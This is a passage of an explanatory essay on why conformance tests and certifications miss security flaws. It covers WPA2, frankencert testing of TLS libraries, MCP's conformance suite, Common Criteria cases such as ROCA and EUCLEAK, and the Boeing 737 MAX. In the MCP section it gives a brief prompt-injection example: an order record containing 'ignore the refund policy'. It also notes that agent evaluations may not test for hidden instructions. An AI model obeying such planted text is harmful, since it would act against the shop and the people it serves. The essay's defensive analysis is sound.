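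The proof covers the design, but a maker can still get the code wrong. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens reported that more than 100 routers that used a particular MediaTek chip accepted replayed copies of message 4, which let an attacker reset the router's counter.

### One test for every maker

The shared standard had spread the flaw to nearly every manufacturer's devices, but it also made the flaw easier to fix. A patched device sends the same messages at the same times as before, but does not install the same key twice. The Wi-Fi Alliance could therefore tell users that patched and unpatched devices would keep working together, though patching one device did not protect a vulnerable device connected to it.

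The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Security Update October 2017* (2017) announced that its certification laboratories now had to test for the flaw. The Alliance also gave its members a detection tool based on Vanhoef's own and said there was no evidence of malicious use. An advantage of a common test suite is that once one researcher has found a flaw, every maker that seeks certification has to deal with it. But a new test arrives only after someone has discovered the problem by other means, and it doesn't protect phones already in use that no longer get updates. Vanhoef later urged the Alliance to fuzz products as well as test whether they work together. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it mishandles any.

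### Why interoperability tests miss wrongly accepted inputs

An interoperability test checks that two products can exchange data. The tester will notice if one product wrongly rejects a valid message, because the connection fails, but not if it would accept an invalid one, because the other product follows the standard and never sends any. Makers get similarly one-sided feedback from customers, who complain about refused connections but rarely notice when a product accepts a connection it should have refused.

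In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) measured how much this can hide in implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its key. The signer may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root authority that the browser trusts. The browser or other client has to check the whole chain, including the dates, the signatures and whether each signer had the right to issue the certificate below it.

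Six widely used TLS libraries each came with 9 to 64 test certificates. OpenSSL had 44 but used only two to test authentication. The slides for *Using Frankencerts* note that most of the libraries' test certificates were well-formed, and show a one-line checker that returns "true" for every certificate, which would pass any test suite made up only of valid certificates.

To get better inputs, Brubaker and colleagues scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates. Their program assembled new ones by taking each field from a randomly chosen real certificate and adding as many as ten random extensions, optional fields that can, for example, restrict how a key may be used. It then signed the results so that the libraries would follow the chain and examine the contents. They generated 8,127,600 of these certificates, which they called frankencerts.

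Nobody could label eight million certificates as valid or invalid by hand, so the researchers used differential testing, giving each frankencert to several libraries and looking for disagreements. If one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, the two have interpreted the standard differently, and at least one may be wrong. The researchers found 208 distinct discrepancies and traced them to 15 root causes by reading the code. The method needed little code or computing power. The script was 367 lines long, and the researchers used three computers. At the reported speed of 200 certificates every 25 seconds, one computer would take about 12 days to test them all.

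Some of the faults were severe. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS accepted an old type of certificate in the middle of a chain, so the owner of one ordinary website with such a certificate could issue a fake one for any other site. GnuTLS's developers had meant to prevent this, but their code set only one of the two necessary flags. Their test suite could not catch the mistake because it contained no certificates of the old type. Three libraries also ignored limits on which sites an authority could vouch for. Of the 16 problems that Brubaker and colleagues list, 12 involve certificates that did not appear in their scan, though an attacker could easily make one.

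OpenSSL, NSS and MatrixSSL had all been certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules. Brubaker and colleagues conclude that this certification does not show that a library authenticates websites correctly. A buyer who took the certification to mean that MatrixSSL was secure in general would have been badly misled.

Disagreement between libraries shows where to look, but the majority isn't always right. In one case, where a restricted authority had issued a certificate to another authority at the end of a chain, most libraries rejected the chain even though the standard permits it. Only GnuTLS had implemented that rule correctly. Differential testing also can't find a mistake that every implementation shares. With WPA2, it might even have misled testers. Comparing Wi-Fi devices could have revealed that Windows ignored a repeated message 3, but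 a tester who then consulted the standard to settle the disagreement would have reported Windows as the faulty one.

### What the Model Context Protocol's tests check

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents and tools from different makers work together, much as Wi-Fi does for devices. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced it in 2024. For the refund agent, a program called a client gets a list of available tools from the shop's order server. The model picks one, the client sends the request, and the server returns the result.

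MCP also has a conformance suite, which its maintainers use to grade software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The suite runs standard scenarios and checks the messages they exchange. The project requires a score of 100% for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, and sets no minimum for Tier 3. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK tiers*, each official SDK's own team runs the suite and publishes the results. The score excludes pending, skipped and disputed tests, and tests of experimental features.

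The suite is much smaller than the set of eight million frankencerts. *Conformance Coverage*, the results page for the mcpkit SDK, lists 30 server scenarios with 42 checks, all passed, and no client scenarios. An SDK can fail six of 30 equally weighted scenarios and still score 80%, so a developer choosing a Tier 2 SDK should find out which ones it fails. A successful run may also include known failures. Plain, a web framework with an MCP package, gives the test program a list of expected failures, the checks its package does not yet pass.

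The Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires each proposed change to the specification (SEP) to have a file that links every requirement to a test or explains why there is none. Many standards bodies could usefully copy this practice. One accepted reason for omitting a test is that the requirement is "not protocol-observable", for instance because it concerns what a client shows on the screen or how the software works internally.

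This exclusion covers much of what matters for safety. If a client is supposed to show the user a $400 refund and wait for a click, the server receives the same request whether the user read the screen, clicked without looking or never saw it. Tests of the messages can't distinguish these cases, just as AGT's gateway tests can't show that a manager reads an approval request. A server can also return a correctly formatted order record in which a customer has written "ignore the refund policy". That message conforms to the protocol, but its effect depends on the model that processes it.

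The latest version of MCP, from July 2026, changes where such problems can arise. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list, the protocol no longer has sessions or an opening handshake. A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a handle, a label that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. This removes some of the kind of shared state that caused problems in WPA2, but each server must now check its own handles. A badly written order server might accept any handle in the right format, including another customer's. Tests that send only each customer's own handle will miss this flaw, so the test suite also needs stolen, expired and invented handles, which the server must refuse.

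The frankencert method would suit MCP well. MCP has SDKs in Python, TypeScript, Go, C# and Ruby, so a tester could send the same malformed or unusual messages to servers built with each and investigate every difference in their responses.

Even tests with valid messages can find faults that are hard to see when a scenario is run alone. *Conformance evidence*, published on Hex, a package repository for Erlang and Elixir, contains the test history of one MCP server package. During development under the November 2025 version of MCP, the server sent a request over an outdated connection. After the developers fixed this, another full run passed 78 checks and failed 2, although both affected scenarios passed when run alone. The server had started sending before the new connection was ready.

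This was a reliability fault, not a known security breach, and the suite deserves credit for exposing it. The developers added a short wait and a new test, then completed ten full runs without a failure. A fault that still occurs in up to about a quarter of runs could fail to appear in ten, so the better reason for confidence is that the developers had found the cause.

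## Common Criteria: certified chips with undetected flaws

Interoperability tests mostly check that products can exchange valid messages. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a laboratory to study the design, run its own tests and, at the higher evaluation levels, attack the product with specialist equipment. Companies and governments have relied on it since about 2000 for operating systems, passport chips and bank cards. Its record therefore gives a good idea of how much a demanding assessment by skilled outsiders adds.

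### Targets, profiles and levels

An evaluation starts with a security target, in which the maker defines the product, lists the security requirements it claims to meet and states the conditions of use. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the maker also gathers evidence that the product meets the target and gives the target and the evidence to a testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, tests the product independently and looks for vulnerabilities.

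A maker can write the whole target itself or start from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product, such as smartcards. A shared profile makes certificates easier to compare, as a shared conformance suite does. But profiles are optional, and Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought they were less widely adopted than the people behind the project had expected.

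National schemes supervise the laboratories and issue the certificates. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs the scheme. A maker or distributor applies as the sponsor, a laboratory that BSI recognises normally does the evaluation, and BSI issues a certification report. The maker pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to please the maker. An evaluation takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs*, a large study of these certificates by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023).

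Buyers often see only the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. The official names, listed by the German standards body DIN, describe work done on the product. EAL1 is "functionally tested", EAL2 "structurally tested", EAL3 "methodically tested and checked" and EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed". EAL5 and EAL6 add semi-formal descriptions of the design, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design, meaning one checked mathematically. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the maker has added requirements beyond the level. One common addition is a tougher search for vulnerabilities, which has its own scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5.

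iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) describes the levels as differing in the rigour and depth of the evaluation. A level therefore doesn't measure how much security a product has. If the refund agent's security target claimed only that nobody could alter its log unnoticed, a laboratory could evaluate that claim at EAL7 without ever asking whether the agent gives money away.

### The users that Windows 2000 assumed

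Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4 in October 2002, after Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on the certification, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Soon afterward, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* why customers could learn so little from the certificate. He asked readers to imagine that they needed software that paints the screen black. He said he could write a program that very reliably paints it red and get that program certified at EAL4.

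The requirements for Windows came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), with some additions. CAPP assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers accidental or casual attempts to get around security, but not determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. Shapiro took this to mean that customers shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, use email, or install software from developers they didn't completely trust. Few offices could work that way in 2002, so the certificate didn't cover the conditions in which most customers used Windows.

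Jim Hughes pointed out on a mailing list that CAPP describes itself as suitable for environments with a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word very unfortunate. He attributed its use to "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who worried that people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

Shapiro was less fair about EAL4 itself when he said it did not require anyone to examine the software at all. The level's name includes testing, and laboratories do test the products. But his main criticism doesn't depend on this claim, because a more thorough evaluation against CAPP would only have made people more certain that Windows met weak requirements. He also acknowledged that CAPP was the most complete operating-system profile available at the time, so Microsoft had not passed over a stricter one.

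An evaluation of an agent could fail in the same way. If its security target assumed that every document the agent reads is trustworthy, the laboratory would have no reason to test for hidden instructions, one of the most important attacks on agents.

The certificate also covered only specific versions of the software. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix. A customer who installed the next security patch was running a version that no laboratory had evaluated, although it was probably safer than the certified one.

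### Infineon's predictable primes

A flaw in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon was much harder to see than the Windows weakness, which anyone could find by reading the profile. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed in 2017 that Infineon's software library had been generating weak RSA keys since 2012 at the latest, a flaw that became known as ROCA. The library was in products certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, the American standard that also failed to expose the faulty TLS libraries.

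An RSA key starts with two large secret primes, p and q. The owner publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can decrypt the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. To find a large prime, software normally generates random numbers and tests each one until it finds a prime, which is slow on a smartcard. Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which only tries numbers of this form:

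p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × … × 167 for a 512-bit key). Only k and a vary from one prime to the next. Since 65537 is a prime that does not divide M, no number of this form is divisible by any of the prime factors of M. Candidates are therefore more likely to be prime, and the card finishes sooner.

The shortcut left too little randomness in the primes. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long, but M accounts for 219 of those bits, which leaves 37 for k. The exponent a adds about 62 bits, so the card chose each prime from about 2⁹⁹ possibilities, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ expected from its length.

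As a small example, let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. If p and q both leave remainders from this list, so does their product N. With the real M for 512-bit keys, only about 2⁶² of 2²¹⁶ possible remainders occur. An outsider can check a public key for this pattern in microseconds, and a random 512-bit N would show it with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁴.

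To break a key, Nemec and colleagues used Don Coppersmith's 1996 method, which can compute a prime factor of N once about half of the factor's bits are known. An attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p after division by M, and Coppersmith's method then finds k if the guess was right. With the full M, there are far too many values of a to try. But the remainder after division by M gives much more information about p than the method needs, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller divisor of M that has fewer possible remainders. In the small example, replacing 210 with 30 cuts the 12 remainders to 4.

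They estimated the cost of breaking one key in the worst case, using 2017 prices. On average an attacker would need half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | $3.7 × 10¹¹ |

The work divides easily among computers, so a thousand cores would break any affected 2048-bit key in under two months. The 3072-bit keys are harder to break this way than the 4096-bit keys because Infineon used a different M for each range of key lengths.

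### Half of Estonia's sampled cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, file tax forms, run companies and vote online. Estonia publishes the cards' public keys in a directory, so Nemec and colleagues could check a random sample of 130,152 citizens. They found 71,417 vulnerable keys, or 55%. All 4,414 keys in a sample of e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were also vulnerable. The keys were 2048 bits long, so an attacker could have broken one for about $20,000 on average without touching the card.

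The researchers told Infineon in early February 2017, but the Estonian government only heard in early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues traced part of the delay to the certification records. In June, an Austrian company had reported the problem in a memo that went to all EU members. The memo named two affected products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The references between certificates did not link the card to the products in the memo, so someone had to notice that they shared the library.

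Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

### Why the evaluators missed the weak primes

According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the foundations of Fast Prime date to 2000, and the function was first used about ten years later, after "thorough reviews". BSI certified the function as part of the library, and the certification process revealed no mathematical weakness. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, described the flaw as subtle and said that Infineon had probably been diligent.

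The attack required clever mathematics, but noticing that something was wrong took much less. Nemec and colleagues became suspicious, without access to the library's code, because the remainders of many Infineon keys were unevenly distributed. Any laboratory with a card and a statistics program could have found this. An evaluator could also have compared Fast Prime with a similar method that Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published in 2006. Their method picks a random number where Infineon always used 65537, and it does not have this flaw. A deviation like this from a published design is a good reason to consult a mathematician.

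Secrecy probably made the flaw harder to find. Nemec and colleagues, citing a BSI report, write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled files, without the source code. But Thomas Roche, who later found another flaw in Infineon's chips, writes that evaluation laboratories do have access to source code. In either case, outside researchers saw neither the code nor the design. Under the scoring system, a product earns extra points if attackers would find it hard to obtain the implementation. Those points may be justified when estimating how difficult an attack would be in the near term, but secrecy also lets a flaw spread to millions of cards before anyone outside notices it.

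A few years earlier, researchers had recovered at least 184 secret keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens whose smartcards had generated primes that were not random enough. According to *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, a laboratory had tested the cards' chip and BSI had certified it at EAL4+.

### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations in 14 years

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described a second flaw in Infineon's library, this time in ECDSA, another method of signing. He demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small security key that people plug into a computer to log in. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number k and consists of two public numbers, r and s. The chip computes s as follows:

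s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, d is the owner's permanent private key, and n is a public constant. Someone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to calculate d.

The chip computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the input. An antenna close to the chip can pick up this timing from the electromagnetic field. Infineon had tried to protect k by first multiplying it by a random number, but chose that number from too small a range. A few minutes of measurements were enough to recover the private key and clone the device for a particular account.

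The faulty code was in Infineon's chips for at least 14 years. From 2010 to 2024, the chips passed about 80 evaluations that included vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, the top two levels. They also passed nearly 30 smaller reviews after changes. If each of the 80 evaluations had even a 5% chance of catching the flaw, independent of the others, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2%.

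The evaluations were not independent, however. One chip model accounts for five of the certificates, and Janovsky and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually does both a product's first evaluation and its later ones. Evaluators also shared a belief about the algorithm. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that said the extended Euclidean algorithm was considered safe against this kind of attack because nobody had published one. As far as he knows, his attack is the first. Because the evaluators shared this assumption, eighty evaluations provide little more evidence about it than one would.

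Roche worked on the attack over two years, with long breaks. He noticed early on that the operation's timing varied, which surprised him in such a sensitive step, but he had to reconstruct Infineon's code from the signals. To do this, he used a cheap smartcard with a similar chip on which he could choose the keys himself. In the summer of 2023 he gave up, thinking it was for good, but he later returned to the project. A laboratory with the source code could have skipped most of the reconstruction, but it would still have needed a reason to spend months on an algorithm that experts considered safe.

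### What the certificates were worth anyway

The EUCLEAK attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs the device and has to open its case, then reseal it convincingly and return it if the owner isn't to notice. Roche estimated that his basic equipment cost about €10,000 and his oscilloscope about €30,000 more. If the security key is a second factor, the attacker also needs the victim's password. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advises people to keep using affected keys, because logging in without one leaves them more exposed to phishing, which is far more common.

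This supports a fair defence of high-level certification. The makers claim only that these chips protect a few secrets even in an attacker's hands, and they keep the chips simple so that experts can examine them. After years of attention, the best published attack on the YubiKey's chip takes a specialist with a laboratory. Evaluators may also have found many easier attacks that the makers fixed before sale. Because laboratories keep their detailed results confidential, the public would never hear of these, and a list of known failures makes certification look worse than it is. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how many flaws it has caught.

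Roche himself relied on the system when Infineon offered him a chip with the corrected library. He declined the chip because he could not verify the fix without the source code, and left the verification to the evaluation laboratory.

The defence is weaker for ROCA. The attacker needed only a public key and rented computers, so the card's physical protections were irrelevant. An evaluation can thoroughly test whether a chip leaks its secret key and still miss that the key was easy to guess from the start.

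### What 5,356 certificates show

Famous cases can't show whether certified products are generally secure, so Janovsky and colleagues examined the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software, sec-certs, compared product names and versions with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known flaws. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

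They found 3,114 vulnerabilities and 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability, about 7% of the total. In 59% of cases, the vulnerability became public after the certification date. The other 41% were already public, although the maker may have fixed them in the certified version without the database showing it. The most common weaknesses included buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. These weaknesses were also common in open-source software, but the comparison doesn't show which group has more flaws.

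The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to see whether higher levels are associated with better security. A value of −1 would mean that vulnerabilities always decrease as the level rises, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
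| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Higher EALs were associated with less severe vulnerabilities, but not with detectably fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlation with severity strong, but at −0.28 it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. It is unlikely to be due to chance, though, and it is somewhat stronger for vulnerability analysis, one of the areas where we would expect a correlation if evaluation helps.

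The near-zero correlation with the number of vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. It covers 2,927 products, but sec-certs found database entries for only 684 certificates in the whole collection. Most of these products therefore count as having no vulnerabilities because sec-certs found no entry for them, so a real benefit could easily go undetected.

The result on severity could have other explanations. Products with high EALs are often simpler than those with low EALs, or of a different kind, and a company willing to pay for a deep evaluation may already have been more careful. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws. The study didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it can't show how much certification itself improves security.

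It also leaves out smartcards, which tend to get the toughest evaluations. The smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database, and sec-certs found only two distinct vulnerabilities for these products, one of them ROCA. EUCLEAK came later. The findings on assurance levels therefore mostly concern other products and are not evidence for or against the defence of high-level chip evaluations.

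The database also covers parts of a product that fall outside its certificate, and sec-certs counts flaws in those parts even though the laboratory never had to examine them. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this matches what buyers expect, giving the example of a certified network camera. Its evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect any malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. Anyone who certifies AI agents, as the private scheme AIUC-1 does, must also choose which parts and attackers to include.

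### When a certified product turns out to be vulnerable

A certificate covers only one version of a product, so a version with a security fix is no longer certified. For minor changes, the maker can get a maintenance update without repeating the full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates issued after a certified product had become vulnerable. In one, the vulnerable feature apparently stayed in the product, with new instructions to leave it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, though all three were public before the certificate was issued. In several, a flaw was declared outside the certificate's scope, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

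The response to EUCLEAK was better but still slow to reach users. Roche informed Infineon and BSI in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that BSI then issued new certificates for three Infineon computer security chips running updated software, and that Germany's identity card was not affected. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had already been replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May. But nobody can update the software on a YubiKey after it is sold, so older keys stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

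EUCC, the EU's successor to the national schemes, makes more of this follow-up a legal duty. The European Commission set it up in Implementing Regulation 2024/482, and it has applied since February 2025. The holder of a certificate must publish a way for researchers to report vulnerabilities, record each potential vulnerability and analyse its impact. If the flaw probably means the product no longer conforms to its certificate, the holder must send its analysis to the certification body without undue delay. The holder then proposes a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible and the flaw is serious enough, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

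The regulation also requires the holder of a component's certificate to tell the certificate holders of other products when a flaw in the component affects them. Under such a rule, Infineon would have had to warn the certified card makers directly, and Estonia might have had months longer to prepare. It would still have had to deal with hundreds of thousands of vulnerable keys on cards already issued.

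## The Boeing 737 MAX: certified, then grounded

Unlike a chip evaluation, which covers one component, aircraft certification covers a whole machine and has to consider how the crew will cope when something fails. On 8 March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Three days later the FAA grounded the aircraft, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

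Two inquiries examined how the aircraft had been certified. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of a panel convened by the FAA, with members from NASA and nine aviation authorities besides the FAA. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Republicans on the committee called that report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails and test records.

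### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise when it was already high. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a steep, high-speed test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance weaken, although FAA rules require it to change smoothly.

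Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet a certification requirement, after first considering small metal vanes on the wings. When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The House committee, drawing on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations, reports that a false reading triggered MCAS on both accident flights, more than 20 times on the first and four times on the second. Leveson's account of software accidents fits the case well, because MCAS responded as designed, but to a situation that did not exist.

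The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the day before, after a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

### A change to a 1967 aircraft

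The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet the current requirements, with some exceptions. The manufacturer does not have to reassess the rest. The rule has a good purpose, since manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one meant certifying the whole aircraft again.

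Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant changes that briefly mentioned MCAS. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the NG, and no change affected them, so they fell outside the reassessment. But a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that regulators also examine unchanged parts that affect the changed ones. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rule, which did not require this.

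Boeing also obtained an exception from part of the current rules on cockpit alerts. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a system that ranks simultaneous warnings so pilots know which to handle first. Boeing argued that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The pilots on both flights then faced several warnings at once. Boeing had also argued that differences from the NG might confuse pilots, assuming that MAX pilots would have experience on the NG. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

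### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing originally designed the MAX's version of MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft's handling near a stall was also unacceptable at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer further at low speed. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told House committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

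Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need for a new analysis.

The existing analysis had weaknesses too. Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure by its consequences, from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and the worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor, with a permitted probability of 1 in 1,000. For an MCAS failure classed as hazardous, the limit was 1 in 10 million. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant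 part of its flight range:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

With this discount, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could meet the limit. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for selecting flight tests and that this use of it was not standard practice.

Boeing also analysed only one combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had rated this combination catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it did not update the analysis afterwards. Because Boeing analysed only this worst case, nobody worked through the simpler and more likely case of one sensor giving false readings, which brought down both aircraft.

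### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a simulated malfunction, typically 1 second to recognise it and 3 seconds to react. Manufacturers had come to assume when designing aircraft that airline pilots would respond within the same 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

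A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight does not. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures and traced the 3-second figure to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots measured substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". At the later rate, the stabilizer could move 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds, unless MCAS reached its limit first. Boeing should have tested more pilots after this, because one slow response doesn't establish how often pilots will be slow.

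Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabilizer far out of position. This is close to what happened on both flights.

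Switching off the stabilizer's electric power did not fully solve the problem either. Pilots who did this before correcting the stabilizer's position had to turn a wheel by hand to move it, and the force needed rose with speed and with how far the stabilizer was out of position. The Boeing engineering simulator that the panel tried did not reproduce these forces, so tests in it could make the recovery look easier than it was.

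### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegated part of this work to selected Boeing employees, who judged on its behalf whether designs met its requirements. American law allows the agency to delegate certification tasks to qualified people in industry, and most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers have far more specialists than regulators do. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

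The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. At first it kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but it later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The panel believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

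These employees were also in a difficult position because they represented the regulator while working for the company it regulated. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving "undue pressure". The House committee found that at least four of these employees knew about the 10-second simulator result, and found no evidence that any had told the FAA. Another had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, but the answer did not change the design.

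### What the rules missed and what Boeing withheld

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee called two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". The international panel wrote more generally that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety."

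This conclusion needs some qualification because the FAA did not have all the relevant information. In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might increase the "certification and training impact". If the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the NG, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on its firm orders alone. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

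Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about it by name, calling it new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system's existence but objects to how Boeing described it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly found that the certification documents would not have made FAA staff aware of MCAS's inputs or the limits of its authority. The panel believes that if staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise the nose.

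Better information might therefore have saved the aircraft, but there is evidence that the rules would have allowed it anyway. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's Boeing office analyzed MCAS in detail for the first time. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, this was also the first time the FAA had a complete picture of how the system worked. The House committee reports that the draft review, dated 8 February 2019, found no non-compliance and nothing that required corrective action. The FAA was reviewing its own approval, so it had a reason to be lenient. Still, the draft questioned some of the assumptions, apparently including pilot reaction time, but did not conclude that relying on them broke any rule.

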